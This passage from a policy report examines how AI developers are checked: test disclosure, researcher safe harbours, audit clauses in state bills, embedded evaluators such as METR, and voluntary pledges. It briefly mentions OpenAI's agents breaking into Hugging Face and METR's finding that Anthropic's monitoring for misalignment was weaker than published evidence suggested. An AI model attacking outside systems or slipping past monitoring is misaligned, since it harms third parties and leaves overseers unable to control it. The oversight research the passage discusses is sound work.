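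The more serious weakness of a reporting rule is that a company can comply with it by describing a bad test in full. The EU deals with this by requiring state-of-the-art testing and leaving the details to the Code, which is easier to update than the Act. The requirement can then become stricter as methods improve, but companies can't always know in advance what will satisfy it. The largest developers also do much of the research that defines the state of the art, so officials may judge companies by standards those companies helped set.

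California could require much more disclosure without prescribing a test method. For every test in a developer's summary, it could require the number of questions and runs, a confidence interval, a description of the elicitation, and either a figure for train-test overlap or a statement that the developer hadn't measured it. A developer with decent records could add everything except the overlap figure in an afternoon, and a reader comparing Heron with Egret would see that the test doesn't show which is better.

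## Outside evaluators and access for researchers

Even if test reports improved, the companies that sell the models would still write them. A developer decides which tests to run, how much effort to put into them and what to leave out of the report, and it may not know about its own worst problem. OpenAI learned of the attack on Hugging Face from the victim, so even an honest report written the day before it found out would have been wrong.

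Outsiders have often found what a company's own staff missed or kept quiet. *SB 813* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill on AI auditing, gives examples from older software. In the 1980s an audit found that American Airlines' booking system listed American's flights first, even when they were longer or more expensive. The company's president defended this to Congress as the commercial reason for building the system. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported racial bias in COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. In 2020 ordinary Twitter users noticed that the site's photo-cropping tool favoured white faces, and Twitter's tests confirmed it.

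### Three ways to check a developer

A compliance audit checks whether a company follows its own framework and the law. In an outside test, evaluators examine the model with the company's help. In open research, people study a released model without asking the company's permission.

Suppose an imaginary company, Norrby, has promised in its framework to test every version of its model Heron for dangerous chemical advice and to have a senior manager approve the results. An auditor who reads Norrby's records might find that the company released two versions without approval, but this wouldn't show whether Heron is dangerous. An outside tester could measure that using a copy of Heron with its safeguards switched off, but might never learn about the missing approvals. A graduate student with an ordinary account might discover that Heron gives the dangerous advice when asked in Finnish, which neither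 Norrby nor the outside tester had tried.

An auditor needs to see the right records. If ten of Norrby's 200 test records show a skipped step, an auditor who reads 20 at random has about a 66% chance of finding at least one of the ten. If Norrby chooses the 20, the chance could be zero. The tester needs time and a suitable version of the model. The student mainly needs Norrby not to close the student's account or sue.

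### A safe harbour for researchers

In March 2024, Shayne Longpre of the Data Provenance Initiative, with Sayash Kapoor, Kevin Klyman and colleagues, proposed a remedy for the student's problem in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Red teaming means adversarial testing, which companies' terms of service often forbid. An automated filter can't easily tell whether someone asking about poisons is testing if the model refuses or wants to poison someone.

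The worry had some basis. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist Reid Southen, who had shown that its image model could reproduce scenes from films. In defending itself against a copyright suit, OpenAI accused the *New York Times* of paying someone to "hack" its products, by which it meant prompting ChatGPT until it repeated articles. American laws against computer intrusion and bypassing digital locks add to the uncertainty.

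Longpre and colleagues asked companies to offer a legal safe harbour, meaning they would not sue over good-faith research that followed their rules for disclosing vulnerabilities. They also asked for a technical safe harbour, meaning companies would not suspend researchers' accounts for such work. Companies could let universities or other trusted bodies vouch for researchers, or at least explain each suspension and allow an appeal. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support.

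Several companies already ran programmes that gave selected researchers free or early access. Longpre and colleagues considered these programmes a poor substitute for independent access because they were underfunded and let companies choose who evaluated them.

The proposal limits the risk of criminals posing as researchers fairly well, since it protects only good-faith work and a company could still block an account that caused harm. Having universities vouch for people, as has been suggested, would help graduate students more than someone like Southen, a film artist with no institution behind him.

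Legislators and officials have done little to make these promises compulsory. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting generative AI research from the ban on bypassing digital locks. It reasoned that researchers' difficulties came mostly from companies' control of their own platforms, which an exemption wouldn't change. If that is right, a company's promise about researchers' accounts matters at least as much as protection from lawsuits.

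### Reporting what researchers find

A researcher who finds a flaw may have nowhere to report it. In 2023, a group of researchers found that ChatGPT, when told to repeat one word forever, would eventually output pieces of its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing, a custom borrowed from software security. AI developers had no common procedure for such reports, and a trick that works on one company's model often works on others.

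*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), whose contributors include experts in software security and law, recommends that researchers follow published rules of engagement and report flaws in a standard format, which would make the flaws easier to reproduce and rank by urgency. Developers would run disclosure programmes modelled on bug bounties, which pay people for finding security holes, but these programmes would cover a much broader range of flaws and include a safe harbour. Shared infrastructure would pass each report to everyone it concerned, including other developers and companies that build on the model.

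Companies have more to gain from this version than from the 2024 proposal, because they hear about a flaw before the public does. But a developer could acknowledge the report and not fix the flaw, so the right to publish after a fixed period gives the researcher some power.

### What auditors and evaluators need

Open research can't show whether a company follows its framework or how it uses models that it hasn't released. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues called for outside experts to verify developers' safety and security claims using deep, secure access to private information. Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, now runs a non-profit devoted to auditing. The paper describes four levels of assurance, so that readers would know how much confidence an audit deserved. The levels range from a time-limited audit to continuous checks that could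 withstand deliberate deception by the company.

Anthropic made a more specific proposal in June 2026. In March 2024 it had expected third-party testing to become a legal requirement eventually, but thought that nobody yet knew which standards to apply. By 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted mandatory tests and audits for frontier models, and compared them to aircraft. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection sets out the terms that Anthropic suggested for evaluators:

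- **Access:** the developer's most capable models, its unredacted risk report and system cards, and reasonable answers to relevant questions
- **Independence:** no financial interest in the developer and no major conflicts of interest among the people doing the review
- **Funding:** government money or a common pool, so that no evaluator relies on a single developer
- **Publication:** a public review of the risk report that says whether the redactions were appropriate and where the evaluator disagrees

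Evaluators would have to protect confidential information, such as a model's architecture or cost, but could otherwise publish their concerns, including concerns about how the developer behaved during the review.

Funding may be the hardest of these to arrange. An evaluator that depends on one developer's fees has an incentive to soften its findings, as credit-rating agencies did before 2008, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own products. Pooled funding weakens that incentive, but evaluators still have a reason to avoid offending a developer, because they could lose access.

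The proposal covers auditors and invited testers but not students with ordinary accounts. Anthropic also has a clear interest in any rules it helps write, since it would be subject to them. Even so, the proposed terms are stricter than any that an American state has enacted.

### The audit clause in American bills

Legislators have put an audit requirement into bill after bill since 2024, and usually taken it out again.

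| Bill | Version | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Passed in August 2024, then vetoed | Every year |
| California SB 53 | Summer 2025 | Every year, starting in 2030 |
| California SB 53 | Signed in September 2025 | None |
| New York RAISE Act | Introduced in 2025 | Every year |
| New York RAISE Act | Final version, signed in March 2026 | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed in July 2026 | Every year, starting in 2028 |
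| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft of June 2026 | Twice a year |
| California AB 1 | Introduced in December 2026 | Evaluators assigned by the state |

The audit clause entered SB 1047 in committee. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* lists audits starting in 2028 among its proposed amendments, and the legislature passed a version that moved the start to 2026. A new state board would have set the auditing standards. Governor Newsom did not single out the audits in his veto message.

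SB 53 originally would have given auditors access to any materials they reasonably needed and sent their findings to the attorney general. Legislators dropped these provisions in early September 2025, shortly before the final votes. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists this among several changes made "to address opposition concerns", along with a cut in the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. Anthropic supported the bill as a whole. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, and the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and another trade association wanted amendments. The analysis doesn't attribute the audit objection to any one of these groups. The final law requires a developer to describe how it uses outside evaluators, but the developer can comply while using them very little.

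It is less clear when New York dropped its audit requirement. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights writes that the state "initially passed" one, which then disappeared during months of negotiation under heavy industry influence. But the requirement seems to have been removed before the legislature voted in June 2025, because the text that both houses passed had developers review their own safety protocols every year and did not mention an auditor. The final version that Governor Hochul signed did not include the requirement either.

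### Who would do the auditing?

Trade associations' main public argument is that qualified auditors barely exist. In a letter about AB 1405, a bill to create a register of AI auditors, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other groups called the auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" and said auditors should have professional certification, a duty of confidentiality and clear standards to follow. An unqualified auditor could indeed leak a company's secrets, or approve a dangerous model and create false confidence in it.

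The Assembly committee's staff thought the letter helped explain why audit clauses kept failing in California, including those in bills on companion chatbots and AI in health care. SB 813 was meant to fill the gap by creating a state commission to write minimum and advanced standards for auditors and set out when an auditor should lose its registration. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless it was amended, arguing that seven commissioners couldn't know enough about every industry that uses AI. TechNet opposed it outright because it feared that each state would write different standards. These are reasonable points about SB 813, but if groups object to audits without standards and then to the standards themselves, audits will be delayed for a long time.

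Laws may have to require audits of frontier AI before there are enough auditors, because few people will train for the job while no law requires anyone to hire them. Illinois dealt with this by passing the requirement and leaving a year and a half to prepare. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported in October that California and dozens of countries wanted mandatory audits, while lawmakers were still learning about the evaluator's job.

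Newsom later signed SB 813, according to Manteca Bulletin's *Newsom signs McNerney’s bill to assess potential AI safety risks*. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* (2026) reported that his office described the state's new laws as the nation's first standards for independent AI audits and assessments. The July version of SB 813 neither required developers to hire an auditor nor created a compliance safe harbour. If someone sued over harm from a model, an auditor's examination of the model would be relevant but would not settle the case.

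### What Illinois kept

Illinois kept its clause partly because OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies it would cover, publicly supported SB 315. Much of the rest of the technology industry lobbied against the bill. Both companies already worked with outside evaluators, so a legal duty to do so was probably less of a burden for them than for rivals that did not.

Legislators also amended the audit requirements to address concerns from Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the state's emergency agency and Secure AI, according to Rewind 93.5, a local radio station. The amendments clarified who could act as an auditor, what an audit had to include and how to protect proprietary information. They also moved the start date from 2027 to 2028.

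Auditors in Illinois will have access to all the materials they reasonably need. Their report must state whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explain any material deviations and assess its internal controls in detail. It must also disclose the method, the people involved and their conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. The attorney general and the emergency agency can see the report. Accounts differ on what the public will get. The Assembly committee's analysis refers to high-level summaries, while the Illinois Senate Democrats refer to redacted reports.

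Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its procedures work as intended. This improves on California's approach, under which only an investigation by the attorney general would uncover a procedure that exists only on paper. But an Illinois auditor checks the company against the statute and the company's own framework, so if Norrby promised very little and did it, the auditor would have to report that Norrby had complied.

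The federal discussion draft, by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, goes further by having a licensed "independent verification organization" also judge whether the framework and the developer's safeguards are adequate. The organization would see unredacted records and could speak to staff, and a federal centre could refer its findings to the Attorney General. Meanwhile, six companies have voluntarily promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors.

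The draft would suspend state laws on model development for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine notes that Illinois will accept compliance with a federal standard in place of its own only if the federal standard requires audits at least as rigorous. A federal law that expressly overrode state laws would override that condition too.

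### The European rule and its exceptions

The EU Code of Practice requires outside tests of models rather than audits of compliance. Under Appendix 3 of its Safety and Security chapter, signatories must test a model with systemic risk themselves and also have qualified independent evaluators test it. Evaluators qualify if they have expertise in the risk and experience testing models, keep information secure and agree to protect commercial secrets.

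A company needs no outside evaluator in two cases. The first is when the new model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already gone through the Code's full process. The second is when the company looked for a qualified evaluator early on, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and couldn't find one. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

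The exception for similar models avoids pointless repeat testing when a developer releases a smaller version of a model it has already tested. But it relies on the developer's own judgement that the models are similar, which is part of what an outside evaluator would have checked. The exception for developers that cannot find an evaluator is sensible while evaluators are scarce. A developer could exploit it by offering too little money or time, although the AI Office may ask how the developer searched and can also test models itself.

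The Code also contains a limited version of the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed. After release, signatories must give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with few safeguards, unless the exception for similar models applies. Signatories may not take legal action against evaluators or close their accounts for testing in good faith and publishing what they find. The evaluators must not disrupt the service, misuse personal data or endanger the public, and must follow the company's procedure for disclosing flaws. That procedure can't normally delay publication by more than 30 business days.

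This measure comes closer to the 2024 proposal than any other set of rules for foundation models, but the company still chooses the evaluators, using criteria that it publishes. Norrby's student could apply, but the measure would offer no protection if Norrby rejected the application. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, by contrast, a national regulator decides which researchers qualify for access to a large online platform's data, and the platform must then provide it.

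### Evaluators assigned by the state

California's AB 1 would have the state, rather than the companies, choose "embedded evaluators" for developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who introduced the bill on 7 December 2026, describes it in *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). She argues that much of what the public knows about recent losses of control comes from companies' voluntary reports, and that accountability shouldn't depend on their willingness to share.

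The bill would also require developers to assess a model's catastrophic risks before using it internally, and would allow the Office of Emergency Services to issue emergency orders. It would lower the computing threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the text. Bauer-Kahan chairs the Assembly committee whose analyses record the removal of many audit clauses, and she wrote some of the affected bills.

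Attorney General Bonta, who is suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, sponsors AB 1 with the advocacy groups Encode and Secure AI Project. The bill also follows a change of attitude in the governor's office, which published "next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight" in November (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Both houses still have to pass AB 1, and because Newsom leaves office in January 2027, his successor would decide whether to sign it. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both lost their audit clauses at this stage or later.

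A state-assigned evaluator would have less reason to please the company. The state would still have to find people who understand frontier models and neither work for a developer nor hope to. It would also need to protect what the evaluators know, because a person with deep access to several leading laboratories would be an attractive target for spies.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Anthropic and OpenAI gave outside evaluators access before any law required it. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that six staff from METR, the non-profit that originated responsible scaling policies, would have access similar to an employee's. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which covers METR and three other organisations: Apollo Research, known for testing whether models deceive people; Transluce, which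 builds tools for examining how models behave; and Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings.

| Arrangement | Access | Control over publication | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with employee-like access | Anthropic can't veto a report but can require narrow redactions | Either side; no law requires it |
| Anthropic's other evaluators | Less than METR has | More limited rights to publish | Either side; no law requires it |
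| Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI | An agreed scope for each | They publish independently; OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays | Either side; no law requires it |
| Auditors in Illinois, from 2028 | All materials reasonably necessary | The developer publishes a summary or redacted version; two state bodies can see the report | The developer can change auditor but must have an audit every year |

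The entries on ending the arrangements follow from the fact that these are voluntary. A contract may require notice before it ends, but no authority could make either company renew it.

METR seems to have the better terms at Anthropic. Someone with employee-like access can follow up a surprising remark in a meeting, whereas an assessor with an agreed scope may have to ask permission first. The power to request delays also matters, because a warning about a model is much less useful after release. Much depends on how broadly each company interprets its right to redact.

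Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom American regulators station inside large banks, but those examiners have more power. They work for an agency that can order the bank to change, and the bank can't send them away. METR can only write a report, and it knows that a harsh one might make Anthropic less willing to continue the arrangement. However, a company that expelled its evaluators after a bad review would have to explain why, and that might damage it more than the review.

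Outside evaluations also repeatedly involve the same few organisations. METR advised Anthropic on its first safety framework and now examines both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a blind spot in its methods would affect the assessment of two leading developers. Anthropic was an investor in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now assesses Anthropic's main rival. Neither connection shows bias, but Illinois law would require an auditor to disclose such conflicts.

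### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October 2026, is the most informative example of this kind of work. It examines Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or to its training of the models to behave well, and the main reason will stop holding as the models improve. METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

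An outsider with only the public version could have questioned Anthropic's reasoning, but METR had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public. Those examples led METR to believe that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the published evidence suggested. A compliance audit might have missed this, since a company can fully comply with a weak monitoring procedure.

Anthropic did not prevent METR from publishing these criticisms, which is good evidence that the right to publish was real in this case. But this is only one case, and a fairly easy one, because METR agreed with the company's main conclusion. A much harder test would be a review in which the evaluator judged the risk to be high just before an important release. The withheld examples also remain secret, so readers cannot check METR's judgement about the monitoring.

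## Voluntary commitments made to governments

METR works inside Anthropic because the two organisations agreed to it. Other promises came out of talks with a government that wanted something quickly and could not or would not pass a law. The company gets credit for making a promise to a president or a summit, and the government has something to announce within weeks. Nobody can take the company to court simply for breaking the promise.

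### What companies promised the White House in 2023

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden administration in a three-page document. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Adobe, signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

The companies promised red teaming by their own staff and independent experts before every major release. They would pay particular attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, models that control physical systems, models that copy themselves, and harms to society such as discrimination.

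The companies committed to keep unreleased model weights in a secure environment, limit access to people whose jobs required it, and run a programme to detect insiders who might steal or leak the weights. They also committed to publish each model's abilities, limitations, suitable and unsuitable uses, and safety test results. The other commitments covered sharing information about dangers, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, marking AI-generated images and sound, studying risks to society, and using AI on problems such as climate change and cancer.

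The July text applied only to models more powerful than every model then available, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, so it did not cover a company's next model if that model only matched GPT-4. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best one. The commitments were to last until regulation on the same subjects came into force. President Trump later revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI, but nobody cancelled the commitments.

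### Did the 16 companies keep their promises?

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. (Klyman and Bommasani also worked on the 2025 transparency index, but Wang is not the Wan who led it.) A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had met the indicator. Leaks, press reports and outside analysis did not count.

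Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 75.6% of them, compared with 89.4% agreement in the 2025 transparency index. They attribute much of the disagreement to the wording of the commitments. For example, it is hard to decide whether a company has "advanced privacy" when the text doesn't specify what that would involve.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. Apple scored lowest at 13%.

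| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated images and sound | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information | 53% |
| Red teaming | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 23% |

All 16 companies described their models' capabilities, which also serves as advertising. Only five published safety evaluations, and only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red teaming had covered every danger on the list. They were also the only companies to show that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let a federal institute test their models.

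Ten of the 16 companies probably scored zero on protecting model weights, although the study's best-known finding puts the number at 11. The text lists Palantir among the companies with zero and in one place gives an average of 17%, but the detailed scores show all three points for Palantir and an average of 23% across companies. The overall average of 53.3% is correct only if Palantir's three points are included. Either way, most of the companies had published nothing to show that they protected their weights as promised.

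This matters less than it seems for some of them, because anyone could already download the weights of Meta's main models, and several other signatories mostly used models that someone else had built. The highest score in the table also needs careful interpretation, because companies that made no image or audio models automatically received all four points for marking such content, as many as Apple earned in total.

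### What the scores can show

Only the commitment on reporting obliged companies to publish anything. A company could have kept the other seven and still scored zero on them. This is a particular problem for weight security, because a detailed public account of a company's defences could help a thief. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that each of the three points was earned by at least one company, so the others could probably disclose more without much danger.

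A point doesn't prove good conduct either. Meta earned one for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse. The scorers gave credit for any constructive step and ignored contradictory behaviour because the commitment did not say how to weigh the two.

The study also cannot show whether the pledges changed what the companies did. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74% and the other ten companies averaged 41%, but the members include the largest developers of foundation models, which had reasons to test and document their models anyway. Measuring the effect of signing would require comparable scores from before July 2023 or from similar companies that never signed.

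The study shows that, more than a year after most companies signed, the public could not tell whether they had kept their promises. It recommends that commitments specify what would count as evidence of success, fit the company's role, and require a public report, perhaps six months after signing.

### The Hiroshima code and the OECD's questions

The G7 adopted a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023, through a process that Japan had started at the Hiroshima summit. The code's 11 actions largely overlap with the White House commitments, including on testing, security, public reporting and labels for AI-generated content. The G7 did not collect companies' signatures, so at first there was no list of companies that had accepted the code.

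In February 2025 the OECD, an international organisation of mostly wealthy countries, launched a questionnaire based on it. Organisations describe in their own words how they:

- identify and evaluate risks
- manage those risks and keep their systems secure
- report publicly on their models
- govern themselves and handle incidents
- help people recognise AI-generated content
- invest in safety research
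- use AI to benefit the wider world

The OECD publishes the answers on one website. This comes close to the regular public report that the White House commitments lacked.

Twenty organisations supplied the first set of answers, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Japanese companies Fujitsu, NEC, NTT and SoftBank. Some of the others were small organisations that do not develop foundation models. Meta and xAI did not submit answers and faced no consequences.

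The OECD reviewed these reports in September 2025 and found that organisations used many methods to evaluate risks, including adversarial testing, and that larger technology companies tended to have more advanced practices. Tools for tracing AI-generated content were still mostly confined to large companies. The findings help show what developers consider normal, but the companies that reported did so voluntarily and probably have better practices than those that did not.

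The questions also concern methods far more than results. Norrby, the imaginary developer of the complaints model Heron, could truthfully write two paragraphs about its safety tests without mentioning that Heron had failed one by giving dangerous advice about household chemicals. The OECD doesn't audit the answers, and they are hard to compare because each organisation writes as much or as little as it likes. A few fixed fields, such as the number of outside evaluators and the date of the last test, would help readers more than longer answers would.

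### Canada's bridge to a law that never came

Canada's industry ministry published a voluntary code for generative AI in September 2023. Its principles included safety, fairness, transparency and human oversight. The code was more demanding than the American pledges in one respect, because developers of systems for public use were supposed to arrange third-party audits before release. Cohere, Canada's best-known developer of foundation models, signed. Tobi Lütke, head of the e-commerce company Shopify, refused, saying Canada needed builders more than referees.

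The government presented the code as a temporary measure until Parliament passed the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. That bill would have made companies assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" systems, with fines of up to C$25 million or 5% of worldwide revenue for the most serious offences. The government had introduced it in June 2022 as part of a larger bill that would also have rewritten Canada's privacy law. Critics complained that it left most important definitions to later regulations, and ministers proposed substantial amendments in late 2023, including duties for general-purpose systems.

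The whole bill lapsed in January 2025 when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau resigned and had Parliament suspended. Evan Solomon, who took over responsibility for AI as a minister that May, did not plan to bring it back in the same form.

Canada's code remained in place after the bill failed in January 2025, but it was no longer a step toward binding law. Companies that signed in 2023 had a reason to prepare, because they could expect an inspector with the power to fine them within a few years. Once the bill failed, they could drop the third-party audits and face nothing worse than criticism. The Canadian case shows how much a temporary pledge depends on the law that is supposed to follow it. It doesn't show that the code caused the bill to fail, since the bill had enough problems of its own.

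### How NIST's framework can acquire legal force

NIST published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, at Congress's direction. It divides risk management into four functions. An organisation *governs* by deciding who is responsible for risk, *maps* the context in which it will use a system and the people it may affect, *measures* the risks with tests and other evidence, and *manages* them by deciding which to reduce, accept or avoid. The Generative AI Profile, a companion document from July 2024, applies the framework to 12 risks and suggests more than 200 actions.

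Texas attached legal consequences to the framework in its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026. The Act prohibits developing or deploying AI with the intent to, for example, encourage suicide or unlawfully discriminate against a protected group. The attorney general can seek up to $200,000 for a violation that the company can't correct. But a company has a defence if it discovers the violation through an internal review and "substantially complies" with the most recent Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework.

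This compliance safe harbour is narrow. Following NIST's advice does not excuse a violation that someone else discovers, but the Act has separate defences for companies that learn of a problem from users' feedback or from their own adversarial testing. Since the Act punishes only intentional misconduct, few companies that take NIST's advice seriously should need the safe harbour.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have given NIST's framework a larger role. It required reasonable care to prevent discrimination in important decisions, such as those about jobs and loans, whether or not the discrimination was intended. Suppose a bank used Heron to help assess loan applications and discovered in an internal review that Heron treated applicants with foreign names worse. The bank would have had a defence if it corrected the problem and otherwise followed the framework or an equivalent. Without the framework,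 the review might only have provided evidence against the bank.

Colorado never applied that version. Legislators postponed it to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law, SB 26-189, which covers notices, explanations and human review of automated decisions. The new law drops both the duty to run a risk-management programme and the NIST defence.

The Texas defence relies on a voluntary NIST framework that sets no threshold for compliance, so a Texas court would have to decide how many of its 200 suggested actions amount to substantial compliance. The defence also refers to the latest version of the framework, so NIST, a federal agency, can change what the defence requires without a vote in Texas. This is a real possibility because the Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025 told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework.

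### The White House accord of September 2026

President Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, about two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The company leaders were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) notes that some of the companies were already doing parts of what they promised.

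Stan reports in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (2026) that Zuckerberg came up with the idea for the accord and circulated the draft. Zuckerberg had discussed it with Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, at a state dinner the week before. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the White House lunch where the others agreed to it, but their companies did not sign.

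In the one-page accord, companies promise internal controls on what their models can do and how they behave, people with enough authority to oversee them, an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to review the reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, nobody announced a way to enforce it.

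The original text gave no dates. The administration's AI task force supplied them at a meeting with the six companies in early December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company must do:

- by 31 December 2026, form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical controls
- by 31 January 2027, have minimum internal standards for those controls, and "aim to" hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance

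The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the task force. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, is one of its vice-chairs (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). In October the task force told developers to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

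| | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 16 companies, in three rounds | Six companies, without Microsoft and Amazon |
| Main subject | Tests, security and public reporting | Who oversees safety inside the company |
| Deadlines | None | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 |
| Who receives reports | The public, on one commitment | A committee of the company's board |
| Who follows up | Nobody | A federal task force |
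| Penalty for a breach | None | None |
| Relation to law | In effect until regulation covers the same subjects | "May make sense to codify" the steps "over time" |

The accord describes companies' actions more precisely than the 2023 text did. On 1 January anyone will be able to ask Nvidia who its auditor is, a question with a definite answer, whereas "advancing privacy" in the 2023 text could not be checked so simply. The accord is less precise about safety, because it leaves each company to write its own minimum standards in January, while the 2023 text named the dangers that companies had to test for.

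The promise to hire an auditor is also weaker than it seems because, as Stan points out, there is no deadline for finishing the audit. A company could hire an auditor on December 31, agree on a small assignment, and receive the report in 2028, when Illinois's compulsory audits begin. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor argues that the accord needs rules for auditors, partly to stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Auditors would benefit from such rules, but the argument is sound because, without a common standard, a company has an incentive to pick the cheaper and quicker auditor.

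A breach might still have consequences outside the accord. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a company that advertised an outside audit it had never commissioned would risk FTC action. The risk would be much lower for a company that missed the deadline and said nothing about it.

### Do pledges prepare the way for law or delay it?

Supporters of voluntary commitments can point to several that lawmakers later used. SB 53 required the safety frameworks that companies had promised at Seoul, and Texas borrowed NIST's profile. *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, an essay by Mingyan Liu for the Federation of American Scientists, adds that companies that help write soft law take part in making the rules instead of fighting them. The essay treats the June 2026 executive order as a possible first step from soft law to binding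 rules. The order asks companies to submit frontier models for federal review up to 30 days before giving trusted partners access, but rules out compulsory licensing.

The accord may unintentionally strengthen the case for compulsory audits. Trade associations have opposed such audits in California by arguing that qualified AI auditors barely exist. Six of the largest companies have now promised to find one within about three months of signing. If they succeed, legislators can cite their example as evidence that annual audits are feasible.

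Critics reply that the administration is using pledges to avoid legislation. Duball calls the accord a stopgap for a federal law that Trump continues to oppose, and reports that Johnson dismissed the legislative proposals of an earlier House task force as "rendered obsolete". Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that on the day of the signing the vice-president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Liu warns that if soft law becomes permanent, companies may go on making promises for ten years that no one can hold them to.

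These statements show what the administration prefers, but not that the accord stopped a law that would otherwise have passed. Congress had failed to regulate foundation models for years before the lunch, and California's latest bill on compulsory evaluation arrived ten weeks after it. The evidence better supports a worry about what an eventual law would contain. Cofone (2026) argues in *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* that providers increasingly set the standards by which others judge their systems. If Congress codifies the accord, it will start from a page that Meta's chief executive drafted, which contains no instruction to withhold a dangerous model.

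The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) concludes that the accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight. Canada's experience supports this and suggests adding an expiry date. The Canadian code was to last until Parliament acted, the 2023 commitments were to last until regulation arrived, and the accord refers only to codifying its steps "over time". A government that wants a pledge to lead to a law could set an expiry date so that legislators would have to decide what replaces the pledge.

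## The first months of European enforcement

On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models, a year after those duties began to apply. The Commission can now fine a developer that ignores formal questions from its AI Office, whereas answering the OECD's questionnaire was voluntary.

### What the Commission can demand

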